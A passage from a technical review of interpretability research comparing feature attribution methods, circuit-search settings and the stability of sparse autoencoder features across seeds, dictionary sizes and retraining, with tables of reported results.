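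The omitted-variable term c appears when other activations usually move with the feature. In the example with two identical features, if a is zero, m depends only on z₂. A probe on z₁ still predicts that raising z₁ by 1 will raise m by 1, because z₂ has always risen too. The true effect is zero, and c accounts for the whole error.

The last term, e, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, so e is zero. Ablation makes a large edit only where the feature is active. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the others, and the slope of m along the feature is 1 on that prompt and 0 on the others. Ablating the feature lowers m by 1 on average, but multiplying the average edit by the average slope gives a fall of only 0.1.

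Guo and colleagues measured these errors for one SAE in each of four models, on tasks such as naming capitals, doing simple arithmetic and completing sentences with the right name. The table covers the features their importance test selected. The first column of results compares the gradient's prediction for steering with the probe's, and the other columns concern ablation.

| Model | Gradient's prediction as a share of the probe's, median | Probe predicts almost no effect but gradient predicts one | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign |
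|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 37% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 30% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 29% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 4% | 97% | 35% |

The probes did worse than a coin flip on the sign, partly because a prediction of exactly zero counted as wrong. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, while the ablations changed the feature at every token after the first. If a feature was never active on the last token, the probe predicted no effect. A probe that read every token might therefore do better than 17–35%. When Guo and colleagues tried probes that averaged over tokens, most of this problem went away, but the probes still exaggerated the effects overall.

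The choice of score also affected which features ranked first. Guo and colleagues steered with the selected features, using a step equal to each one's highest observed activation. The gradient score had ranked the most effective feature first in 16 of 28 comparisons, against three for the importance test and one for the size of the probe's coefficient. They also used each score to choose sets of up to ten features and ablated these sets on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe coefficient for every model and task. The sets chosen by the importance test came closer to the gradient sets, and in Gemma-2-2B they had larger effects on average.

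This agrees with OpenAI's finding that attribution found more features that could steer a model than activation differences did. Gradients can still be inaccurate. At steps five times as large as the highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most features. But if a safety claim concerns what happens when someone suppresses a feature, a list based on correlation measures something else, however stable it is.

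### Seven settings for one circuit search

The tests so far compared formulas that measure clearly different things. Méloux and colleagues compared several formulas that researchers use for the same purpose. They kept the data fixed and searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven combinations of settings. They then calculated the Jaccard index between each result and a "median" circuit. For each task, at least one of the seven combinations produced the median circuit exactly. The number of connections is in brackets.

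| Scoring formula | Combining prompts | Replacement value | Later year | Right name | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | Sum | Second prompt | 0.42 (23) | 0.29 (3) | 0.54 (18) |
| Gradients at both ends | Sum | Second prompt | 0.42 (16) | 0.07 (9) | 0.58 (16) |
| Integrated gradients, activations | Sum | Second prompt | 0.10 (17) | 0.13 (12) | 0.53 (24) |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | Sum | Second prompt | 0.57 (16) | 0.18 (7) | 1.00 (25) |
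| Integrated gradients, inputs | Median | Second prompt | 0.09 (10) | 1.00 (6) | 0.84 (21) |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | Sum | Average | 1.00 (28) | 0.18 (7) | 0.96 (24) |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | Sum | Average by position | 0.30 (33) | 1.00 (6) | 0.81 (22) |

("Gradients at both ends" averages the gradient on the original prompt and on the second prompt. The two versions of integrated gradients move either the activations or the model's input in equal steps.)

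The circuits are tiny, with only 3 to 33 connections, so one more shared connection can change the index a lot. This makes the lowest values, between 0.07 and 0.10, weak evidence of almost total disagreement. The 0.07 comes from two circuits, with nine and six connections, that have one in common. If they had shared two, the index would have been 0.15.

Some circuits score low mainly because they have fewer or more connections than the median circuit. On verb agreement, the circuit from gradients at both ends scores only 0.58, yet 15 of its 16 connections are in the median circuit. The most extreme case is the name task in the base model, Llama-3.2-1B, where the same formula produced a circuit that includes all seven of the median circuit's connections but has 448 in total, so the index is 0.016. The low value for integrated gradients over activations on the "later year" task is harder to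 attribute to size, since only four of that circuit's 17 connections are in the median circuit.

Several rows differ from the median circuit in more than one setting, so we can't always tell which change was responsible. The comparison is cleanest for verb agreement, where the first three rows of the table differ from the median circuit only in the scoring formula and have indices of 0.53 to 0.58. Changing how the scores were combined or which baseline value replaced the original had less effect, with indices of 0.81 to 0.96. The formula therefore mattered more than the baseline for this task, the opposite of what Koenen and Wright concluded for model inputs.

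The four formulas are all supposed to estimate the effect of replacing a connection's value with the one from the second prompt. Since their results differ, at least some of them must be estimating that effect badly, and exact patching would show which.

The circuits could differ and still work equally well. For the "later year" task, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs, and the seventh on 41%. The rates for the other two tasks were also similar across settings, but at 69–82% for names and 73–76% for verbs, they were too high for the circuits to count as alternative explanations.

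The error also varied surprisingly little. On the "later year" task, all five settings that took replacement values from the second prompt had an error of 20%, whether the circuit had 10 connections or 23. On the name task, the same five settings all had an error of 69%. Such small circuits may hardly affect the output, in which case the error mostly reflects the replacement values in the rest of the model. Measuring the error of an empty circuit would test this. Until someone does, an unchanged error is weak evidence that two circuits are equally good.

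The evidence from GPT-2 small is somewhat better. On the name task, its circuits disagreed with the full model on only 10–14% of inputs. Taking the median over prompts, or using an average as the replacement value, left the 20-connection circuit unchanged. Changing only the formula lowered the index to 0.70, 0.39 or 0.04. But the same doubt applies, because the circuit with an index of 0.04 had only five connections and an error of 10%, compared with 11% for the 20-connection circuit.

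In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the resampling, scoring formula, replacement values, averaging and pruning together, producing 330 circuits for the "later year" task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit. About 40 appeared in more than half of the circuits, and the most common appeared in 92%. A claim about the most common connections would therefore hold under most changes of method, but a researcher couldn't defend any one of these circuits as *the* mechanism.

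### Disagreements that remain

An analyst can remove many disagreements between attribution methods by asking a precise question, such as "How much would the log-probability of this harmful answer fall if I replaced this feature's activation with its average?" This specifies the output, the baseline and the intervention. The analyst can then rule out correlations and plain gradients, because they don't estimate that change in log-probability. Exact ablation gives the correct answer, and any difference between it and an attribution score is an error the analyst can measure.

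Ablating two million features would take too long, but the analyst could ablate every feature that reaches the top 500 under any of several formulas and rank those features by their exact effects. This would settle most disagreements about their order. It would miss a feature that all the formulas underestimate, and features with nearly equal effects would still swap ranks when the prompts changed.

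A vaguer question, such as how much each feature *contributed*, can leave a disagreement that no amount of computation will resolve. Suppose

m = z₁²z₂ + 0.2z₂

with both activations equal to 1 and both baselines equal to zero. These are the exact scores:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.53 | Feature 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.70 | Feature 2 |
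| Ablation of one feature | 1.00 | 1.20 | Feature 2 |

All three methods use the same output and baseline, and none is wrong. The ranking changes because they divide the features' joint effect differently. Only ablation corresponds to an experiment on a single feature, so it is the natural choice for a claim about one feature. Its scores add up to 2.2, but the total change in m is only 1.2, so a claim about suppressing both features still requires ablating them together.

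Analysts also still have to choose a baseline, because nothing inside the model makes one baseline correct. The choice matters most when a safety argument relies on the absence of worrying features. A feature that is equally active on every prompt scores zero against its own average, even if removing it would completely change the model's behaviour, so an analyst who reports only the average-baseline list would miss it. For such arguments, it is safer to make a list for each reasonable baseline and investigate any worrying feature that ranks high on at least one of them.

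## Retraining the sparse autoencoder

Changing the prompts or the ranking formula can only reorder the features in a dictionary. But if the sparse autoencoder is retrained from another seed, even the top-ranked feature may have no counterpart in the new dictionary.

Estimates of how often this happens range widely. Paulo and Belrose studied Llama 3 8B and Pythia-160M, Gerasimov and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. All three groups used TopK SAEs and gave every run the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

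| Model | Features in the SAE | What counts as reappearing | Share that reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder matches in both of two other runs | 64% |
| GPT-2 small | 16,384 | Decoder matches in one other run | 75% |
| GPT-2 small | 16,384 | Decoder matches in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |

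The two GPT-2 figures describe the same SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues took one of their 96 SAEs as a reference and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing as the share of the other 95 that contained a match. The average chance was about 75%, which is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its chance is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. By that standard, 52% of the features were stable, 10% were unstable and 38% were in between.

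Part of the remaining gap comes from the matching rule, since Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree. Dictionary width may matter too. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries had a smaller share of features in common, but Gerasimov and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The Llama SAE also differed from the others in its model and training text, so we can't tell how much of its low figure is due to its size.

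Features also differ widely in how often they reappear, which a single percentage doesn't show. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each other run, only about 1% of a dictionary's features (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight others. The actual share was about 35%. Some features therefore turn up in most runs and others in almost none, and a researcher who has trained only one SAE can't tell which are which from the list alone.

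### Which features disappear

Losing unstable features would matter little if they had no influence on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by masking features, or setting their activations to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), so they masked four times as many of them to compensate. Masking unstable features barely worsened the reconstruction, and GPT-2's next-token predictions got only slightly worse when the masked reconstruction was put back into the model. Masking the smaller set of stable features did much more damage.

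This is good evidence that most unstable features are unimportant on ordinary text, but weaker evidence about rare behaviours. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand can hardly change an average over all tokens, even if it determines the model's output on that one. Such a feature might be active on the very prompts used to rank features for harmful answers. The researchers also chose the masked features at random, so they could have missed a few influential ones among the roughly 1,600 that were unstable.

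The unstable features seem to be mostly trivial. When a language model wrote a short explanation of each feature, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tor", while a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

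One exception is a feature Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia-160M that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activity well, but the feature matched to it in another run was very different, with an alignment of only 0.10.

A clear explanation of a feature isn't evidence that the model has learned anything. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and many of the features still got high explanation scores. Retraining the SAEs with a new seed revealed the problem, because very few of these features reappeared, whereas the trained GPT-2 kept a large group of stable features over a wide range of matching thresholds.

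### The price of a stable dictionary

The sparsity rule strongly affects stability. This table shows results for SAEs with 16,384 features at the same layer of GPT-2. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several values of k.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
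|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are by far the most stable, which helps explain why earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common. But with about 60 active features, a ReLU SAE leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK, so its feature rankings can't reflect how the model uses those additional 6 or so percentage points.

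The trade-off isn't strict, however. JumpReLU with 93 active features explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has only a third as many unstable features. A researcher who wants a reproducible list could switch to JumpReLU and lose little, although the comparison covers only one layer of one small model.

Within TopK SAEs, a larger k improves reconstruction but lowers stability. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they paraphrased prompts. In Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that the stable share of features fell from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. About 69% of the features in the k = 256 SAEs were dead (never active), but even among the live ones, the stable share was only about 16%. Lowering the matching threshold to suit these SAEs didn't close the gap either.

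The activations at that layer have 512 dimensions, so k = 256 allows half that many active features. A limit that loose may do little to favour one dictionary over another. The many dead features also suggest that training went badly, so the collapse may not be typical of large k in bigger models.

### How two good dictionaries can disagree

In the synthetic experiment described earlier, SAEs reliably recovered the 80 features that each had their own direction, but not the 20 that shared a plane. A smaller example shows how this can happen.

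Suppose that part of each activation lies in a plane and can point in any direction within it. An SAE covers the plane with three features, 120 degrees apart. When retrained with a new seed, it learns three directions halfway between the old ones.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | a₁ = (1, 0) | a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) | a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Second seed | b₁ = (0.5, 0.87) | b₂ = (−1, 0) | b₃ = (0.5, −0.87) |

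The first SAE reconstructs the activation (1.5, 0.87) as 2a₁ + a₂, and the second reconstructs it as 2b₁ + b₃. Both reconstructions are exact and use two active features. The same is true all over the plane, because every point lies between two neighbouring feature directions in each dictionary. If the activations are spread evenly, the two dictionaries score equally well in training, and which one the SAE learns depends on its starting weights. Yet no a has a cosine above 0.5 with any b, so none of the first SAE's three features reappears in the second.

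The ranking also changes. If the behaviour m is the first coordinate, a₁ and a₂ get attribution scores of 2 and −0.5, while b₁ and b₃ get 1 and 0.5. Each pair's scores add up to 1.5, but a list that keeps only scores above 1.2 would include a₁ and nothing from the second dictionary.

A feature that doesn't share its plane with others is easier to identify. If the activation is often just 2a, a dictionary that contains a can represent it with one active feature, while a dictionary that contains only mixtures of a with other directions needs several, so the limit on active features favours a. In the synthetic data, each activation was a sum of eight of the 100 features, and on average only 1.6 of those eight came from the plane. A couple of learned directions could represent almost any combination of features from the plane, whichever true features it contained.

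The data still contained traces of the true features. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations for which the SAE used exactly one unstable feature, added the reconstruction error back to that feature's contribution, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were noticeably closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were. The method requires knowing how many true features there are, so it isn't a practical fix for a language model.

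In GPT-2, the unstable features spread over around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, so they don't all lie in a single plane. But they seem to occupy the same region in every run. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. This fits the idea of a shared subspace, although Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

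Paulo and Belrose give a different explanation. SAE training has many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve, and different starting weights can lead to different solutions even when one is better than the rest. Both explanations could be right. The difference matters because a better training method could fix the problem of local optima, but it wouldn't determine which of two equally good dictionaries to use.

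### Training for longer

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8%, only about two percentage points below its value at one billion tokens. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

Reconstruction levels off well before the features settle, so it is a poor guide to when they have settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference with samples of 25 million and 50 million, but only 17% and 29% of the features, respectively, matched under the strict matching rule. With five million activations, only 2% matched, even though reconstruction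 was only modestly worse.

Even these figures may be too high for runs with different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list as examples, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs had started from the same weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grow, SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples will end up with the same features if four conditions hold. Both SAEs must have the same training objective, each sample must become representative, training must approach the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. The steering wheels violate the last condition. Both would still be equally good with infinite data, so more training can't be relied on to remove every unstable feature.

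### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to find out which features are stable takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. For each feature, they measured crowding, which is the feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They then trained a classifier on crowding and five other statistics, including how often and how strongly the feature is active, to separate features that reappeared in both of two other runs from those that reappeared in neither.

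The classifier's AUROC was 0.869 with all six statistics, 0.816 with crowding alone, and only 0.610 with activation frequency alone. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These scores probably make the task look easier than it is, because the test excluded features that reappeared in only one of the two runs.

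The same classifier worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 after the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model, but 0.414 without rescaling, which is worse than guessing. A researcher could use a tool like this to flag the entries on a top-100 list that are least likely to reappear after retraining, but not to find features the dictionary has missed.

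Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were *more* stable, although they had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to leave more room for alternatives. Accidental matches may explain some of this apparent stability, since a crowded feature has many near neighbours in the other dictionary and can match the wrong one. But matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest candidates showed almost no correlation, so the matches seem to be real.

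This result is compatible with the shared-subspace explanation, although it seems to conflict with it. The three spokes of the steering wheel are unstable and lie in one plane, but they would count as isolated by this measure because the cosine between any two of them is −0.5.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers choose how many features an SAE learns, and a different number gives a different set of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. The second-smallest had 1,536 features, and 657 of them had no close match in the smallest. One of these 657 responded to "make sure", and the nearest features in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

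Leask and colleagues tested whether such features carry new information by inserting features from the larger SAE into the smaller one, one at a time. Features without a close match in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, while those with a close match usually made it worse because they duplicated information already there. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some features, and a ranking based on it could not have included them.

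However, a larger dictionary can replace a smaller one's features as well as add new ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A large SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and represent the blue square with just one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations even if the model itself handles colour and shape separately.

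When a larger dictionary splits a feature into several, a cause can fall in the ranking. Suppose that blueness raises m by 1, and that half the prompts show something blue, which is equally often a square, a circle or a triangle. In the small dictionary, "blue" has an average score of 0.5. In the large one, "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" each have an average score of about 0.17. An unrelated feature with a score of 0.3 would rank below "blue" in the small dictionary but above all three blue features in the large one, even though the model hasn't changed.

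Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in real dictionaries. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, to break each direction into simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and several other things. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features may not break down fully into simpler ones.

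Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose and recommend trying several. For a safety argument, following this advice means checking whether the worrying features, or the combinations that contain them, still rank high at each size.

### Making dictionaries more stable

A simple remedy is to penalise large weights during training. Jedryszek and Crook did this for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among live features, the share that matched across seeds under the strict rule rose from less than 2% to about 35%. Steering with a feature also had the expected effect in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%.

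With the penalty, about 90% of the features died. In the SAEs used for steering, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. In absolute terms, the gain in shared features is therefore much smaller, from at most about 330 to about 600. The steering result also leaves out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE, because they had no valid explanation. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate to 8.0%, not much better than without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by selecting a smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare the penalised SAE with an ordinary SAE of that size.

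Their SAEs were also unusually unstable without the penalty. Fewer than 10% of decoder directions had a match in another run, compared with about 50% with the penalty. Lim and colleagues found that 64% matched in both of two other runs for ordinary TopK SAEs on the same model and layer, though with dictionaries half as wide and different training settings. Training an ordinary SAE better might therefore improve stability as much as the penalty does, without leaving most of the features dead.

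Pooling features from several runs looks more promising. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible features and trained it briefly, on about two million tokens. The new SAE had few unstable features and reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and a modest number of source SAEs was enough to achieve this.

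The pooled dictionary did slightly better on tests of explanation and of finding known concepts, but slightly worse on two tests of changing a specific behaviour by ablating features. On one of these, its score fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The loss is small, but researchers often rank features in order to ablate them. Pooling also multiplies the compute needed for training, and by design it drops features that few runs learn. Someone checking that nothing worrying ranks high would be safer examining the whole pool, including the rare features.

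Other remedies restrict which dictionaries an SAE can learn. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights, so that features can't drift into regions without data. This made dictionaries more stable in vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text but couldn't get competitive reconstruction. They also tried giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary little, which reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

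*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) puts the features in a fixed order by training the SAE to reconstruct activations well from its first feature alone, from its first two, from its first three, and so on. To see why this can help, suppose the activations in a plane have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and that feature activations can be negative. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane then reconstruct the activations perfectly. But the first direction alone leaves an error of 1 if it follows the higher-variance axis and 2.5 if it is 45 degrees away, so the best first feature is the one along the higher-variance axis. If both variances were equal, every direction would leave the same error and the ordering wouldn't help.

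On synthetic data with known features, ordering raised the average cosine similarity between matched features across seeds from 0.57 to 0.66. Their average cosine similarity with the true features rose much more, from 0.48 to 0.81. Without ordering, the learned features were closer to each other across seeds than to the true features, so part of their stability came from shared errors. In a second synthetic test, however, ordered SAEs were no more consistent than the best alternatives.

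The gains were also mixed on Gemma-2 2B, where Wang and colleagues compared ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which apply the same idea to just a few group sizes. About the first thousand features of the ordered SAEs were more stable, but their average stability over all 4,096 features was lower. Ordered SAEs also took more compute to train and reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. They might suit someone who needs a short list of the most important features, if those features come early in the order, but not someone who needs the whole dictionary to be reproducible.

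Using the same seed every time would produce much better agreement, but that agreement would be little evidence that the features are stable. When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs from the same starting weights on different texts, the average cosine between matched features was 0.8. They suspect that this is partly because the later features had hardly moved from their random starting positions. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, so features in two of those SAEs may also match partly because they started in the same place.

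## Whether importance carries over to a retrained dictionary

A researcher who finds an alarming feature at the top of a ranking usually cares more about what the feature does than about its exact direction. The researcher's conclusion still holds if a retrained dictionary contains a feature that does the same thing and also ranks near the top. Most of the figures in the previous section don't show whether this is the case, because matching by cosine similarity shows only that the new dictionary has a feature pointing in a similar direction.

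A feature's counterpart in a retrained dictionary can have a similar direction but a much lower score. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's formula multiplies the projection of the activation x onto the feature's direction d by the slope of m along d, which gives (x·d)(g·d), where g is the gradient of m. Suppose the counterpart has a cosine of 0.7 with d, the usual threshold for a match, and the rest of its direction is at right angles to both x and g. Each factor is then multiplied by 0.7, so the counterpart's score is 0.49 times the original. If the original feature scored 1.5 times the cutoff for the list, its counterpart would fall below the cutoff. With a cosine of 0.95, the counterpart would keep about 90% of the score.

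### Ablating a feature and its partner

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li directly compares the effects of matched features. Li used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and picked 128 features at random from each. Li then found each feature's one-to-one partner in the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Finally, Li ablated the two features in each pair separately and recorded how each ablation changed the model's final output on 500 new images.

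Call the first change δ and the second δ′. The error of a pair is

error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over all the images. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change. A partner whose ablation has the same effect at half the strength just passes. So does one whose effect is equally strong but points about 29 degrees away.

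| Setting | Active features per token | Pairs that pass | Close matches that pass | Features that pass in all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 552 | 12% | 304 of 512 | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 223 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 76 | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 | 57% |

Pairs almost never passed by chance. When Li matched features to those of SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed at their random starting values, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations gave one pass in 5,120 pairs. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the partners, none of 4,608 pairs passed. So the features that carry over do so because the SAEs have learned something in common.

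The choice of 0.25 as the bound doesn't affect the overall result much. The pass rates in the table would range from 7.5% to 61% with a bound of 0.1, and from 16% to 75% with a bound of 0.5.

A close match in the table has a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder, similar to Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. No other pair passed in these settings, so a close match seems necessary. It isn't sufficient, since 208 of the 512 close matches at DINOv2's layer 6 failed.

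The reason is that 0.7 is too low a threshold. Consider only what the two features add to the activations at their own layer. If c is the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of the sizes of those activations, then the error at that layer is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

The best possible ratio is r = cρ, which leaves an error of 1 − (cρ)². For an error of 0.25 or less, cρ must be at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51, even if they are active on exactly the same tokens.

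Stricter checks predict the outcome well. A rule that requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 was wrong for only 57–86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule that applies the 0.25 bound to the error at the features' own layer was wrong for 23–34. One pair that passed this second check had an error of 0.178 at its own layer but 0.451 at the output, on images not used to select it.

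The 12% for layer 6 may be unusually low. Only a fifth of the pairs there were close matches, and the SAEs were hardly sparse, with 552 active features per token to describe an activation with 768 entries.

As with reappearance, some features carry over to almost every new seed and others to almost none, which the overall pass rates don't show. In the third setting, 57% of features passed in all four new seeds, and these features account for about four-fifths of all the passing pairs. If every feature had the same 70% chance of passing in each new seed, only 24% would pass in all four.

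Li tested whether several features in the second SAE together make the missing feature's contribution. The test replaced the partner with the best weighted sum of *all* the second SAE's features, fitted on separate images. The number of passing pairs rose only slightly, from 304 to 345 in the first setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the third. Fitting a feature's contribution on one set of images may not be the best way to find such a group, but the result gives little support to the idea that most missing features are merely split among several others.

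Matching labels did little to predict which pairs would pass. Li tried to label features by the objects they responded to, but fewer than one in ten got a label. When both features in a pair had labels, the labels matched in all 201 passing pairs and in 29 of the 30 failing pairs. The sample is small, but it suggests that a retrained dictionary can contain a feature with the same label as the original but a noticeably different effect.

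A partner that passes may still rank differently from the original, because its overall effect can be anywhere from half to one and a half times as large. A safety ranking also uses a single number, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer, which may depend on a small part of the output change where the two ablations disagree. Li sampled features at random, so the pass rates describe typical features of image models, not top-ranked features in a language model.

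### Features at the edge of selection

A partner can also lose its influence because it fails to activate. This is a particular risk in TopK SAEs, where a feature's activation depends on how its encoder score compares with all the others. In the study of attribution graphs described earlier, Li defines a feature's *margin* as how far its score must move to change whether the feature is active.

In the first section's example, the five encoder scores are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, with k = 2. The second feature is active with a margin of 0.3, because it would drop out if its score fell below 0.9. The third is inactive with a margin of −0.3, because it would become active if its score rose above 1.2. If ablating a feature in an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.2, to 1.0, and raises the third by 0.2, to 1.1, the third feature replaces the second. Its activation jumps from 0 to 1.1,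 while the second feature's falls from 1.2 to 0.

The standard attribution graph, which assumes that the same features stay active, predicts that the second feature's activation will fall to 1.0 and the third's will stay at zero. Even if it estimates the scores exactly, it misses nearly all of the change.

Such swaps are common because many features score close to the cutoff. In the five public pairs of SAEs that Li tested, the closest inactive feature's score typically needed to rise by only 0.008–0.018 for the feature to become active. That helps explain why zeroing a single feature usually changed which features were selected at the next layer. Reducing its activation by just a tenth changed the selection in 19–25% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or dropped out accounted for 73–84% of the total change in activations, measured by squared size. In a pair of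 ReLU SAEs, where activations rise smoothly from zero, the figure was only 5%.

Li's remedy is to add the predicted changes to all the scores and then apply the TopK rule again. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 74% of the true change to 12%.

The improved graph predicted the SAE's activations better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the model's behaviour worse. Li put the predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference for the correct verb form after nearly 5,000 ablations. The improved graph's predictions of how this preference would change were off by 0.285 on average, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

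The SAE's reconstruction error explains this result. When one feature replaces another, the reconstruction jumps, however small the original edit. The model's own activation moves only a little, so the reconstruction error must shift in the opposite direction to offset the jump. Li's test held that error fixed, so nothing cancelled the jump. A test that also updated the error might favour the improved graph, and this one covered a single task in a small model. But the result suggests that much of the reshuffling happens in the SAE's description of the activation and has little effect on the model. A list of the downstream features that an ablation switches on or off could therefore change a great deal between two analyses while the model does almost the same thing.

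### Rebuilding one seed's graph from another's

Li also tested whether the connections in an attribution graph survive retraining, by training pairs of SAEs on Pythia-70M from six seeds. Because features in different seeds rarely correspond one to one, Li wrote each feature's encoder and decoder directions in one seed as combinations of a few directions from the other. These combinations translate one seed's graph into the other's features. A score of 1 means the translation reproduces the graph exactly, and 0 means it does no better than a graph with no connections.

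Over the whole graph, combinations of features scored 0.57, while pairing each feature with a single partner scored 0.22. Only a fifth of the decoder directions could be fitted well by one feature from the other seed. Most individual connections therefore have no exact equivalent after retraining, though groups of features can reproduce many of them.

The more practical comparison uses only the first seed's features that are active on a given token. The translation scored 0.85 when the second seed's graph included all its features, but 0.47 when it included only the second seed's active features, as attribution graphs normally do.
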